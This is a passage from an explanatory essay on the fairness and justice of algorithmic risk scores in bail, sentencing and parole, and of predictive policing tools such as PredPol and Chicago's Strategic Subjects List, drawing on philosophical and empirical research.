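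So the conclusion depends on how large that bias is, and the researchers can't measure it with their data because nobody recorded which defendants had committed crimes. They rely on other research instead. Black people make up an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users in the United States, for example, but 29 percent of drug arrests. The researchers also note that their estimate of racial bias in COMPAS scores is close to an 11 percent racial gap that another study found in pretrial detention. They call the similarity a strong indication that biased arrests are responsible, but similar gaps in risk scores and detention could easily have different causes.

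The kind of bias also matters. Suppose 40 out of 100 Black men and 40 out of 100 white men in a city sell drugs, and police catch 20 of the Black sellers and 10 of the white ones. A tool trained on these arrests will wrongly treat the Black men as twice as risky. But the 20 Black men police caught really were selling drugs. The main error is that the tool underestimates the risk of everyone else, especially the white men. Labelling fewer Black men as high risk would make the tool fairer between the races without making it better at identifying who sells drugs.

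Wrongful arrests are different, because leaving them out makes a tool more accurate about crime. The parity model flagged 143 fewer of the Black people whom police later rearrested. If most of those people had done nothing, or nothing that police would have pursued elsewhere, the change did the public very little harm. If many had committed burglaries, their victims did not benefit from the fact that a white burglar would have been less likely to get caught.

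The argument is most persuasive for drug offences, where there is good evidence that arrests don't match behaviour, and less persuasive for serious violence, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues tried to predict. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai maintain that the evidence doesn't show that Black people commit more violent crime once researchers account for factors such as poverty and neighbourhood. But a tool predicts what people will do in the circumstances they live in. Green, who does not defend these tools, says that the racial difference in risk is real, goes beyond biased arrests, and results from oppression rather than any inherent difference. If he is right, equalizing detention rates would reduce safety somewhat for as long as courts detain people by risk, and the case for doing it would have to be that justice is worth that loss.

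The 2017 estimates are uncertain too. Any racial bias in arrests for violence would distort them. They also count only what Corbett-Davies and colleagues call "immediate" effects, leaving out the later effects of jail. Green cites research finding that pretrial detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend afterwards, with no net effect. If that holds for the people whom a fairness rule would release, the long-term increase in crime from releasing them could be much smaller than 7 or 9 percent.

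A county may be able to reduce the disparity without giving up accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues, who found that developers can almost always build several models that are equally accurate overall but affect groups differently. A county that uses the first accurate model it finds may be accepting a larger gap than it needs to. It can look for a model with a smaller gap without settling how biased the arrests are, but as long as base rates differ, even the best of these models will fail one of the metrics.

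## Is it just to detain or punish people for what they are predicted to do?

A few years ago, New York City introduced a bail tool with almost no racial gap in its recommendations. On recent data, it recommended release for 83.9 percent of Black defendants and 83.5 percent of white defendants, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024). On the same data, the city's old tool recommended release for 31.7 percent of Black defendants and 41.1 percent of white defendants.

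The new tool still leaves about 16 percent of each group without a recommendation for release. If a judge jails one of these people because of their score, that person can't complain that the tool favours another race, but can say that nobody should go to jail for something they haven't done. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no disparity, and describes detention based on risk as a form of "precrime".

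### Desert looks back

Retributivists think the state may punish people because they deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* divides the view into three principles: people who commit serious wrongs deserve proportionate punishment, it is good in itself that they get it, and it is wrong to punish the innocent or to punish the guilty disproportionately. *Positive retributivism* includes the first two principles, so desert gives the state a reason to punish. *Negative retributivism* requires only the third, so desert limits punishment, but the reason to punish could be something else, such as preventing crime.

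Proportionality also has two parts. *Ordinal proportionality* requires harsher sentences for worse crimes and equal sentences for equally serious ones. *Cardinal proportionality* requires each sentence to fit its crime, whatever other people get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Retributive Justice* shows why ranking isn't enough. A state could rank every crime correctly on a scale of fines from $1 to $100, or on a scale of prison terms from 40 to 60 years, but a $100 fine is too lenient for murder and 40 years in prison is too harsh for littering.

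Berman (2020) points out that philosophers also disagree about whether a sentence can be disproportionately lenient. If only overly harsh sentences can be disproportionate, a judge can give a low-risk offender less than he deserves without wronging him.

A risk score doesn't measure desert, which depends on what a person did and how much he was to blame for it. Many people think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime, but the 19-year-old's age raises his risk score. Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin estimated in 2018 that age accounted for roughly 60 percent of the COMPAS score for violence. A judge who takes a high score as a sign of bad character may therefore be counting a defendant's youth against him.

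### The right to be treated as an individual

A defendant may also object that the court is judging him by what other people did. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1977 that jailing someone on a statistical prediction is unjust, however accurate the prediction, because it denies him equal respect as an individual. But we rely on other people's histories whenever we predict what someone will do, so it isn't obvious what a right to such respect forbids.

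The legal scholar Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, argues that people are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they shape their lives through their own choices. To respect this, a judge has to meet two conditions:

- *Character*: she gives reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has shaped his life, if it is relevant and reasonably available.
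- *Agency*: she predicts his choices in a way that leaves room for him to decide otherwise.

An employer breaks the character condition if he rejects an applicant for an old conviction and ignores obvious evidence that she has reformed. A judge would also break it if she jailed a man because of his risk score and refused to consider his two years of sobriety.

But Eidelson says that respecting individuals doesn't require us to give up statistics. The agency condition doesn't rule them out either. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, points out that a statistical claim is only about what is likely and leaves open what the person will choose. On this account, a judge can use a risk score if she also considers what the defendant has done with his life.

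This may leave out what is most troubling about jail. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen observe that wrongly locking someone up disregards their autonomy but doesn't obviously disregard their individuality. A judge could study a man's life carefully and still have no right to jail him.

### When could a prediction be fair to the person it burdens?

Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, interprets the right differently. She thinks the state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and not only by their average results. Less crime in the city doesn't compensate a man who sits in jail because other people like him broke the law. She would allow a factor in a prediction only if it meets three conditions:

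- *Control*: people can deliberately change or avoid it.
- *Transparency*: they know that officials use it, well enough to criticise the practice or press for reform.
- *Burdens*: any unavoidable extra burden is outweighed by benefits to the same people who bear it.

Under these conditions, a county could not use most of the factors behind the 22-year-old shoplifter's score on the Public Safety Assessment. He can't control his age, and Jorgensen would probably exclude his pending charge because she considers previous contact with the police a marker of disadvantage. Only his conviction and his missed hearing clearly reflect things he could have avoided. The tool's public scoring rules satisfy the transparency condition, but the county would still have to show that using those two factors helps him more than it harms him, which is hard if it keeps him in jail for three weeks.

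Jorgensen concludes that these conditions rule out the most common uses of prediction in bail decisions and against street crime. She is more hopeful about using it against fraud and wage theft. These offences are easier to predict and each tends to harm more people. The people who commit them are usually well-off, and extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance to them.

Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, thinks this concedes too much. Sabera argues that treating people as individuals in criminal law means never punishing them for anything beyond their own actions, and that negative retributivism is the theory that best ensures this. On this view, prediction should play no part in punishment or policing, however well a tool scores on fairness metrics.

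Sabera makes a strong objection to the control condition. COMPAS asks people how often they feel discouraged and whether their friends have been arrested. The answers depend heavily on where people grew up, even though they may seem to be within a person's control. Jorgensen recognises the problem and excludes friends' arrest records, but it's hard to know which other factors to exclude.

Sabera also objects that using prediction against fraudsters but not burglars would violate ordinal proportionality, because people who committed the less serious crime could get harsher treatment. This is only partly right. A fraudster who gets an extra month because of a prediction may still serve far less time than a burglar, so sentences can still match the seriousness of the crimes. But two people who committed the same fraud would get different sentences, which does violate ordinal proportionality.

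Sabera also goes further than Eidelson. Eidelson's conditions concern how we form judgments about people, and someone could accept them without being a retributivist. The ban on predictive punishment comes mainly from the theory of punishment that Sabera adds.

### Is jail before trial a punishment?

A ban on punishing people for what they are predicted to do may not cover jailing defendants before trial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually define punishment as hardship imposed on purpose, in response to a supposed wrong, and as a way of condemning it. A judge who jails a defendant to stop him from fleeing isn't condemning him for anything. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that allows judges to detain dangerous defendants before trial, partly because it considered such detention regulation rather than punishment.

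Pre-trial detention is harder to justify than punishment in one respect, because the state can't say that the defendant deserves it. Dhami and van den Brink (2022) note in *A Multi-disciplinary and Comparative Approach to Evaluating Pre-trial Detention Decisions* that the decision to detain takes away people's liberty while the law presumes them innocent.

Preventive detention is often compared to quarantine, in which the state confines people who have done nothing wrong because they might infect others. But unlike an infected person, who can't choose whether to be contagious, a defendant can choose not to commit a crime. If detainees, like people in quarantine, give up their freedom for other people's safety, they have a good claim to decent conditions, the shortest possible stay and perhaps compensation. A county that holds them in an ordinary jail and pays them nothing is treating them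 much like convicts.

Sabera argues that a court may never punish someone on a prediction but may, in rare cases, detain someone before trial. On this view, detention is acceptable when a person's own highly suspicious actions threaten grave harm, because posing such a threat "can be seen as a form of desert". Sabera adds that many of these people have already committed a separate offence, such as preparing an armed robbery.

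The argument that dangerous people deserve to be detained before trial doesn't work well. A person with a deadly infection poses a grave threat but deserves no punishment for it. If the threat has to be culpable, the state should prove that at trial, but a bail hearing comes before the trial. Treating preparation for a crime as a separate crime doesn't help either, because the court still has to decide whether to detain the defendant before trial on that charge.

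Suspicious actions and predictions also overlap more than Sabera's contrast suggests. Suppose a man texts his former girlfriend that he will kill her. A judge who jails him is predicting what he will do, based partly on what other men have done after sending such messages. This differs from using a score that counts his age because he chose to make the threat.

The legal philosopher Antony Duff draws this line better. He argues that respect for autonomy requires us to presume that people are harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. But this seems to permit a tool that counts only proven threats and past violence, so it is an argument against some of the inputs to a prediction, not against prediction itself.

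Sabera accepts that, on this view, a court could not keep a convicted person locked up beyond his deserved sentence to stop him from inciting genocide, even if he seemed very likely to do it. Many people who dislike risk scores would want an exception for that case, and they would then have to say how likely and how serious a harm must be to justify longer detention.

### The case for better predictions

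Consequentialists evaluate a practice by its results, so they compare a risk assessment tool with the judge who would otherwise estimate the risk herself. New York law requires judges deciding bail to consider the risk that a defendant will miss court. Mullainathan stresses that different judges treat similar defendants differently in such decisions, and that the same judge can vary from one day to the next.

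In 2018 Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tested what an algorithm could do instead, using more than 500,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Nobody could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers made use of the fact that some judges were stricter than others with similar cases. They had the algorithm select the riskiest people among those whom lenient judges had released, until the share jailed matched that of the stricter judges. Because they knew how these people had behaved after release, they could compare the results with those of the stricter judges.

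They estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates, their main measure of crime, by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42 percent without increasing missed court dates. The estimates for violent crime also fell in the first case. These gains were possible because judges had misjudged the risk many defendants posed. Ludwig and colleagues report that judges jailed about 10 percent of people who posed almost no risk, and released nearly half of a group of defendants who had a four-in-five chance of failing.

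This is a serious challenge to anyone who opposes risk scores but expects courts to go on detaining people. If judges now jail 1,000 defendants, the largest estimate implies that they could release 420 of them by ranking risk better, without more missed hearings. If courts refuse to use the tool, those 420 people stay in jail because of a judge's less accurate prediction. Someone who thinks it is wrong to jail innocent people has a strong reason to want fewer of them jailed.

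But the result came from a simulation, and real judges can ignore a tool. Ludwig and colleagues assume that judges would achieve only a quarter of the possible benefit, which they put at about 1,000 fewer jail stays a year in New York. The formal evaluation of the city's new tool was unfinished when they wrote in 2024. Ludwig also runs the research centre that helped build the tool.

Their accounting also shows what can go wrong when officials put a price on liberty. They estimate that the government saves about $300 for each day a person isn't in jail, and they value that person's freedom at about $19 a day, or $2,200 for an average stay of 115 days. The value of freedom comes from an estimate of what defendants would pay to avoid jail, and most of them have little money. A higher value would only strengthen the case for using the tool to release people. But a city can also use better predictions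 to reduce crime while jailing just as many people, and it is more likely to choose that if it puts a low value on a day of freedom.

The simulation compares two ways of predicting within a system that jails people for what they might do. An opponent of that system could agree with all its results and still argue that the court should release the other 580 people too, at least if they have done nothing to forfeit their freedom. The opponent would then have to accept whatever harm some of them do.

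### Letting risk decide within limits

*Limiting retributivism* is the criminologist Norval Morris's compromise for sentencing. He thought desert is too vague to give an exact sentence. Nobody can say whether a particular robbery deserves 47 months in prison or 48, but most people would agree that a week is too little and thirty years too much. Desert therefore sets a range. Within that range, a judge may consider risk and other practical purposes, and should choose the least severe sentence that serves them. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, adopted a version of this in its 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code's sentencing provisions.

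Suppose Neil and Owen each robbed a shop with a knife, hurt nobody and took $200. Each has one earlier conviction for theft. Neil is 45 and has a job, while Owen is 20 and unemployed. A risk assessment tool gives Neil a low score and Owen a high one. Most people in their state think such a robbery deserves three to five years in prison, and a retributivist judge would choose four.

A consequentialist would compare the harm prison does with the harm it prevents. Suppose that a year in prison does as much harm to the prisoner, his family and taxpayers as one robbery does to its victims. Keeping Neil in prison for a year would prevent an average of 0.2 robberies. Keeping Owen there would prevent an average of 1.6 in the first year, and 0.1 fewer in each later year as he gets older. Leaving deterrence aside, prison does more harm than good for Neil from the start. For Owen it does more good than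 harm for six years, and equal amounts of each in the seventh.

| View | Neil | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive retributivism | 4 years | 4 years |
| Negative retributivism, as Sabera applies it | At most 4 years | The same as Neil |
| Jorgensen's conditions | No change because of the score | No extra time for his age or unemployment |
| Limiting retributivism | 3 years | 5 years |
| Consequentialism | No prison | 6 years |

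In the two retributivist rows, the men are assumed to be equally to blame. A retributivist judge who thought Owen's youth made him less to blame would give him a shorter sentence than Neil, whereas his youth lengthens his sentence under the views that count risk.

Limiting retributivism rules out the sixth year for Owen, but he still serves two years more than Neil for the same crime, which violates ordinal proportionality. He serves those two years because of a forecast, even if a judge describes his sentence as the normal one and Neil's as a discount for low risk. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* similarly approved of using scores to divert low-risk offenders.

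The compromise also depends on how wide the range of deserved sentences is. If anything from one to fifteen years could be deserved, desert would rule out very little, and the score could determine most of the sentence. A judge can't assume that the range in the statute is the deserved one, because legislatures often set very high maximums.

### Parole and offers of help

Parole boards were the first to use these tools. Jorgensen traces them to Chicago in 1933, where officials sorted prisoners into nine groups by factors such as marital status, work history and earlier arrests, and told the board how often past members of each group had been rearrested.

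Prediction is easier to defend at parole than at bail, because a court has already convicted the prisoner and set his sentence. If a man deserves five years and the board refuses to release him after three, his punishment still doesn't exceed what he deserves. But if the sentence is "two to twenty years", the board in effect decides the punishment, and a risk score can add many years to it. The results also depend on the tool. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* credits a forecasting tool in Pennsylvania with reducing both violent and non-violent crime, and describes another, at a New York prison, that led to low-risk people being wrongly denied parole.

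A high score could also be a reason to help someone. *Restorative justice* aims to repair the harm a crime has done, often by bringing together the offender, the victim and the people around them. Some of its supporters reject punishment altogether, but Altman (2023) argues against this position in *The justification and scope of restorative justice*. In the robbery case, both men might meet the shopkeeper, hear what the robbery did to her and agree to repay the money. The court would use the score only afterwards, perhaps to offer Owen the first place in a job scheme because he seems more likely to rob again.

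Sabera also accepts algorithms in long-term crime policy if officials use them to find the causes of crime rather than to forecast what particular people will do. For example, a state might learn that robberies by young men rise when youth employment schemes close, and then reopen them for everyone.

Offering Owen a place on a job scheme does him little harm even if the forecast is wrong, but only if he is free to refuse it. If the court sends him to prison for missing a class, the scheme has become part of his sentence, imposed because of his score.

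## What is fair when an algorithm decides where police go?

People on a street can't refuse a police patrol the way an offender may be able to refuse a place on a job scheme. The place-based tools that guide patrols divide a city into small areas and rank them by the amount of crime predicted for the next shift. The fairness metrics that researchers built for risk scores are poorly suited to these rankings.

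One reason is that the tool flags places rather than the people who bear the consequences. Suppose a city has 10,000 blocks and a tool flags 20 of them for tonight. Burglars strike in 15 blocks, 2 of which the tool had flagged. The false positive rate is 18 out of 9,985, or about 0.2 percent. The rate would be tiny in any neighbourhood, because very few blocks have a burglary on any given night. It also doesn't show how many people officers stopped in the 18 flagged blocks where no burglary happened.

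A patrol can also change the outcome the metric uses. If a burglar sees the police car and goes home, a correct forecast looks like a false alarm. If officers search a man and find drugs, the forecast looks right, though they might have found just as much a mile away.

The hardest problem is that a patrol is both a benefit and a burden. Jail is bad for the defendant, so it is clear which kind of error hurts him. But a patrol may protect a woman from burglars and also stop her son on his way home, and she may want more protection and fewer stops.

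### What a city could equalize

Suppose two districts, East and West, have 10,000 residents each. Without patrols, East would have 400 crimes a year and West would have 200. The city can afford 600 patrol hours a week. In either district, each weekly patrol hour prevents half a crime a year and leads to two stops of innocent residents a year.

| What the city equalizes | Weekly hours (East, West) | Crimes a year (East, West) | Stops of innocent residents a year (East, West) |
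|---|---|---|---|
| Stops per innocent resident | 300, 300 | 250, 50 | 600, 600 |
| Patrol hours per crime | 400, 200 | 200, 100 | 800, 400 |
| Victimization | 500, 100 | 150, 150 | 1,000, 200 |

The city can meet only one of these standards at a time. If it equalizes stops, people in East suffer five times as much crime as people in West, while equalizing crime means that innocent people in East face five times as many stops. Under equal hours per crime, East has twice as much crime and twice as many stops of innocent people as West, even though the standard sounds like a neutral compromise.

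The rows all have the same totals, 300 crimes and 1,200 stops, and differ only in how these are distributed. A utilitarian who counted only the totals would have no reason to prefer one row to another. Someone who thinks the state should first help whoever is worst off would have to decide whether a robbery or a series of pointless stops makes a person's life worse.

A city can ease the conflict by changing what officers do on patrol. If officers in East made half as many stops per hour, patrolling each district for equal hours per crime would also result in 400 stops in each. In the trial of procedural justice training, trained officers made far fewer arrests than other officers, which suggests that the burden of an hour's patrol isn't fixed.

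### How old records keep patrols in place

All of this assumes that the city knows how much crime each district has, but it has only records, which partly reflect where police went in the past. Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled the resulting feedback loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using an urn of coloured balls to represent the records.

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in A and 40 in B because they used to patrol A more. The urn holds 60 balls for A and 40 for B.

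1. Each day the department draws a ball at random and sends its only officer to that district. A has a 60 percent chance of getting her.
2. She has the same chance of finding a crime in either district.
3. If she finds one, the department puts the ball back with another of the same colour. If she doesn't, it just puts the ball back.
4. The next day, it draws again from the updated urn.

After the first discovery, the expected number of balls for A is 60.6 out of 101, which is still 60 percent. On average, A keeps 60 percent of the patrols forever, although it has half the crime. The new records can't correct the old ones, because the officer finds crime in each area in proportion to how often she patrols it.

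In any one city, luck also affects A's share of patrols, which drifts at first and then settles. If the department starts with 60 and 40 records, A's share will probably settle between 50 and 70 percent. If it starts with only 6 and 4, A's share could easily end up anywhere from 30 to 86 percent.

Real departments don't usually assign patrols by drawing lots, and a simpler rule can do worse. If this department always sent its officer to the district with more records, district A would get every patrol and, after 100 discoveries, would have 160 of the 200 records.

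The model gives a different result when the districts' crime rates differ. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 50 percent of her visits to A and 40 percent of her visits to B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send about 56 percent of patrols to A. In the model, A's share instead gradually approaches 100 percent, even if B began with most of the records, so a modest difference in crime eventually leaves B with almost no police.

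Ensign and colleagues proposed filtering the records that go into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. When the officer finds a crime, the department draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball belongs to the other district. With 60 balls for A and 40 for B, she goes to A 60 percent of the time, and the department keeps 40 percent of what she finds there. For B, the percentages are reversed. Multiplying them gives 24 percent for each district, so equal crime now produces equal numbers of new records. After 1,000 new records, A would have about 560 records in total and B about 540. In the unequal case, A's share would settle at 56 percent.

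The filter removes only the effect of where police go. If officers in A search people they would leave alone in B, they will find more crime per visit in A, and the filtered records will still exaggerate A's crime. The model also leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols. The correction makes patrols proportional to crime, which is the middle row of the table. A city that wanted equal stops or equal victimization would need to do something else.

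Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call about a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. But in the model, these reports don't remove the loop without the filter. The loop therefore matters more for some crimes than for others. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses supply about 80 percent of crime reports, and police at the scene supply about 6 percent. But drug possession usually has no victim to call the police.

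### A simulation in Oakland and a trial in Los Angeles

In the best-known study of the problem, published in 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting system, on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California.

The algorithm comes from research on earthquake aftershocks. Each small box on the map has an expected rate of crime:

**rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)**

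Here μ is the box's long-term background rate. Each recorded crime raises the rate by an amount that fades at a speed set by ω. In total, one crime adds θ expected crimes, so if θ is 0.2, ten burglaries should lead to two more. Police then patrol the boxes with the highest rates.

Lum and Isaac compared the forecasts with their own estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and census data. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, while police records clustered in a few neighbourhoods. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports that the software would have sent police almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reports that Black residents would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white residents. When the simulation increased discovered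 crime in targeted boxes by 20 percent, the algorithm predicted crime in those boxes with increasing confidence.

Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs. PredPol's defenders also said it didn't forecast drug crime, but Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which the company's lobbyist listed drug crime among the things it predicted. The study still shows only what the algorithm does with skewed records, since no officer ever followed these forecasts.

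Officers followed PredPol's forecasts in a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day they got a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether the algorithm or a human crime analyst chose the boxes, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not arrests.

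Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on days when the algorithm chose the boxes with arrests on days when it did not. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Total arrests on the algorithm's days were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to higher crime there. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9 to 8.5 percent in the third.

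These results are good evidence against the fear that the software would immediately make arrests more racially skewed. But the trial compared the software with human analysts, so if their maps were just as biased, it would have found no difference. Because the maps alternated from day to day, the trial also couldn't detect a feedback loop that builds up over years. Arrests per crime measure only one of the burdens of policing. An innocent person in one of the algorithm's boxes was in a place with twice as many arrests, and the higher crime that justified them might not matter to him. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on stops or searches and couldn't tell whether the usual pattern of arrests was itself biased.

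PredPol's founders carried out the study, according to an article by The Markup in the AI Incident Database, so they also had a stake in the result. In its own analysis of the software, The Markup (2021) noted that few independent reviews existed because the companies had not released their raw data.

Official summaries overstate how certain it is that the algorithm's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts' patrols. CrimeSolutions reports that the algorithm's patrols reduced crime by 7.4 percent compared with the analysts' patrols. But according to Brantingham and colleagues, at average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4 percent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 percent with the analysts'. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

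### Baltimore and the direction of bias

More recent research relies heavily on simulation and complicates the lesson many people drew from Oakland. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used Baltimore's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols. They compared PredPol's method with two versions of an ordinary hot spots map, which doesn't model how risk changes over time. One version used a month of records and the other at least a year.

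The researchers ran the simulation in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports were included. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers would detect 75 percent of crimes. In half of the settings, residents also reported 40 percent of crimes. The crimes police detected or heard about influenced the next day's patrols.

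PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when the researchers compared shares of police, and in six when they compared police with crime. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in only three under the longer one. A city that tested PredPol for a few weeks might therefore pick it as the fairest option and miss the growing inequality. *FairSense* (2025), another simulation study that includes patrols, also measures how much unfairness between districts increases over time.

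The direction of the bias depended on the data. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol increasingly directed patrols towards Black neighbourhoods. With records of all crimes, it shifted them in most settings towards white neighbourhoods, such as Canton and Mount Vernon. So a city can't assume it will get Oakland's result, and going back to hot spot maps alone won't end the feedback loop.

Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of Baltimore's crimes, so they counted any bias in the records as the truth. Their simulated patrols also never prevented a crime. A city can learn more from the results about how these methods behave than about which one would be fair to use.

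### Crimes that nobody reports

The Baltimore simulation gave every neighbourhood the same rate of reporting, which is unrealistic. Suppose two districts each have 100 robberies, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. A forecast based on reports will give the first district twice as many patrols, leaving the second with too little protection. A forecast based on drug arrests may instead lead to too many stops, and the same neighbourhood could suffer both problems.

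In a study described by Semsar and colleagues, Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues simulated this problem for Bogotá. They generated artificial crimes, then removed some from each district based on how often victims there went to the police. Two forecasting models both predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting, whatever the actual level of crime.

Policing can also affect whether people call the police. Isaac cites a 1998 study by Steven Levitt in which a 10 percent increase in officers per resident went with a 1.5 percent increase in the reporting rate for household theft. That would create a weak feedback loop even in data that contain no arrests. He also cites Matthew Desmond and colleagues, who estimated that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Michael Zoorob disputed that finding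 in 2020, but if the finding is right, police violence can lower a forecasting tool's estimate of crime in a neighbourhood.

A department can look for such gaps without knowing the true level of crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes grouping areas with similar patterns of crime and checking whether reporting in any area differs from the rest of its group. A difference isn't proof of unreported crime, according to the paper, but it shows the department where to start asking questions.

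### Would the evidence still work in a just world?

Better records would not satisfy everyone. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems that send police to the same minority neighbourhoods. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city and, when someone reports a violent crime, searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to them.

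Both systems expose innocent people in those neighbourhoods to more police mistakes. Yet the forecast seems more unfair, and Loi and colleagues argue that the usual theories can't explain why. A city could equalize the two systems' false positive rates by demanding stronger evidence before it acted on a forecast, and the forecast would still seem worse. Deborah Hellman's objection to compounding an earlier injustice applies to both systems, so it doesn't explain the difference either. If segregation and poor schools led to more crime in a neighbourhood, the cameras, like the forecast, bring extra police to people who have already been wronged.

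Their explanation is that the two kinds of evidence depend on injustice in different ways. They propose a test, which they call *counterfactual independence*:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative.
2. Ask whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative.
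4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

Historical records of violent crime predict future violence partly because redlining (the refusal of mortgages in minority areas) led to segregation and poor schools, which led to concentrated poverty. Loi and colleagues think that without that history, past crime would do little to predict where the next crime will happen, so the records fail the test. Camera footage passes because a camera records whoever is in front of it, whether or not the society is just.

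A city can still use evidence that fails the test, but it should be more cautious about punitive uses, such as extra patrols and searches. The failure also gives the city an additional reason to use the evidence for support, for instance to decide where to put street lights or pay for mediation.

Some crime maps pass the test. Pickpockets like busy stations because passengers are crowded together and distracted. Nightlife districts have fights because people drink there until late. These places would attract crime in a just society too, so records of that crime pass. A forecast based on a run of break-ins on one block over several nights also passes.

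In that last case, the two parts of PredPol's formula differ. The temporary boost after each burglary reflects a pattern that would probably exist even in a just world, while the background rate μ may reflect decades of segregation. A department could keep the boost and drop μ, though its predictions would be somewhat less accurate.

Most places are harder to classify than a station. Suppose a nightlife district lies in a poor, segregated part of the city, and half its robberies would happen even without unjust policies. Loi and colleagues reject the neighbourhood records because the value of those records depends "at least in part" on unjust policies. If any contribution from injustice is enough to fail the test, nearly every crime map in an American city will fail. If the evidence only has to keep some value once that contribution is removed, many maps will pass, because crime would presumably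 cluster to some degree in any city. The test doesn't specify how much of the evidence's value can depend on injustice before it fails.

Injustice can also affect how well the cameras protect people, because the system starts only when someone reports a crime. If people in one neighbourhood are afraid to call the police, the city will look at footage from there less often. Evenly placed cameras will then protect them less, even though the footage is equally good evidence everywhere.

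### Lists of people

Some police forces have ranked people as well as places. From 2012, Chicago police used the Strategic Subjects List to estimate who was likely to be involved in a shooting. They visited some people with high scores at home and gave them letters explaining why they were at risk. One of them, a 22-year-old Black man named Robert McDaniel, had no record of violence and didn't know he was on the list until an officer came to warn him, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*.

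Hung and Yen (2023) examine the list in *Predictive policing and algorithmic fairness*. The model scored everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence and whether or not a court convicted them. It gave no score to people who had been shot but never arrested. The public dataset contained almost 400,000 people, most of them with low scores, and reporters found that it covered 56 percent of the city's Black men in their twenties.

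About 85 percent of the people with the highest score were Black men, who made up 15 percent of Chicago's population. Black men were also about 72 percent of the city's homicide victims in 2017. Hung and Yen therefore argue that the disparity alone doesn't prove discrimination. If the city had used the list only to offer protection, most of the help under demographic parity would have gone to people much less likely to be shot.

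The scores did contain information about risk. The developers estimated that about one in three people with the highest scores would be involved in a shooting or homicide within 18 months. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, concluded in 2019 that helping the roughly 10,000 people at highest risk could prevent a quarter of the city's shootings.

The problem was largely how police used the list. In 2016 they attempted 1,024 visits and completed 558, and only 26 people came to a meeting about the help available. In gang raids that year, they arrested 280 people who had scores, though Hung and Yen point out that these people weren't arrested for being on the list. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, without proper training in how to use them. The city ended the programme in November 2019.

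Hung and Yen blame police actions more than the algorithm for any cycle of patrols, arrests and rising scores. They are partly right, since a list of likely victims could have gone to hospitals or social workers. But developers who count arrests in a score and then give that score to police should expect such a cycle. Whether a person on the list was treated as a potential victim or a potential suspect depended on which officer read his score.

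### What dangerous neighbourhoods are owed

People who defend these forecasts point to the victims of crime. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as common in Black neighbourhoods in the United States as in white ones. If the state owes everyone equal protection, it seems to owe these neighbourhoods more police, and a city that ignored good forecasts to spread its patrols evenly would leave Black residents in greater danger. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they had an accurate forecast and failed to act on it for fear of bias.

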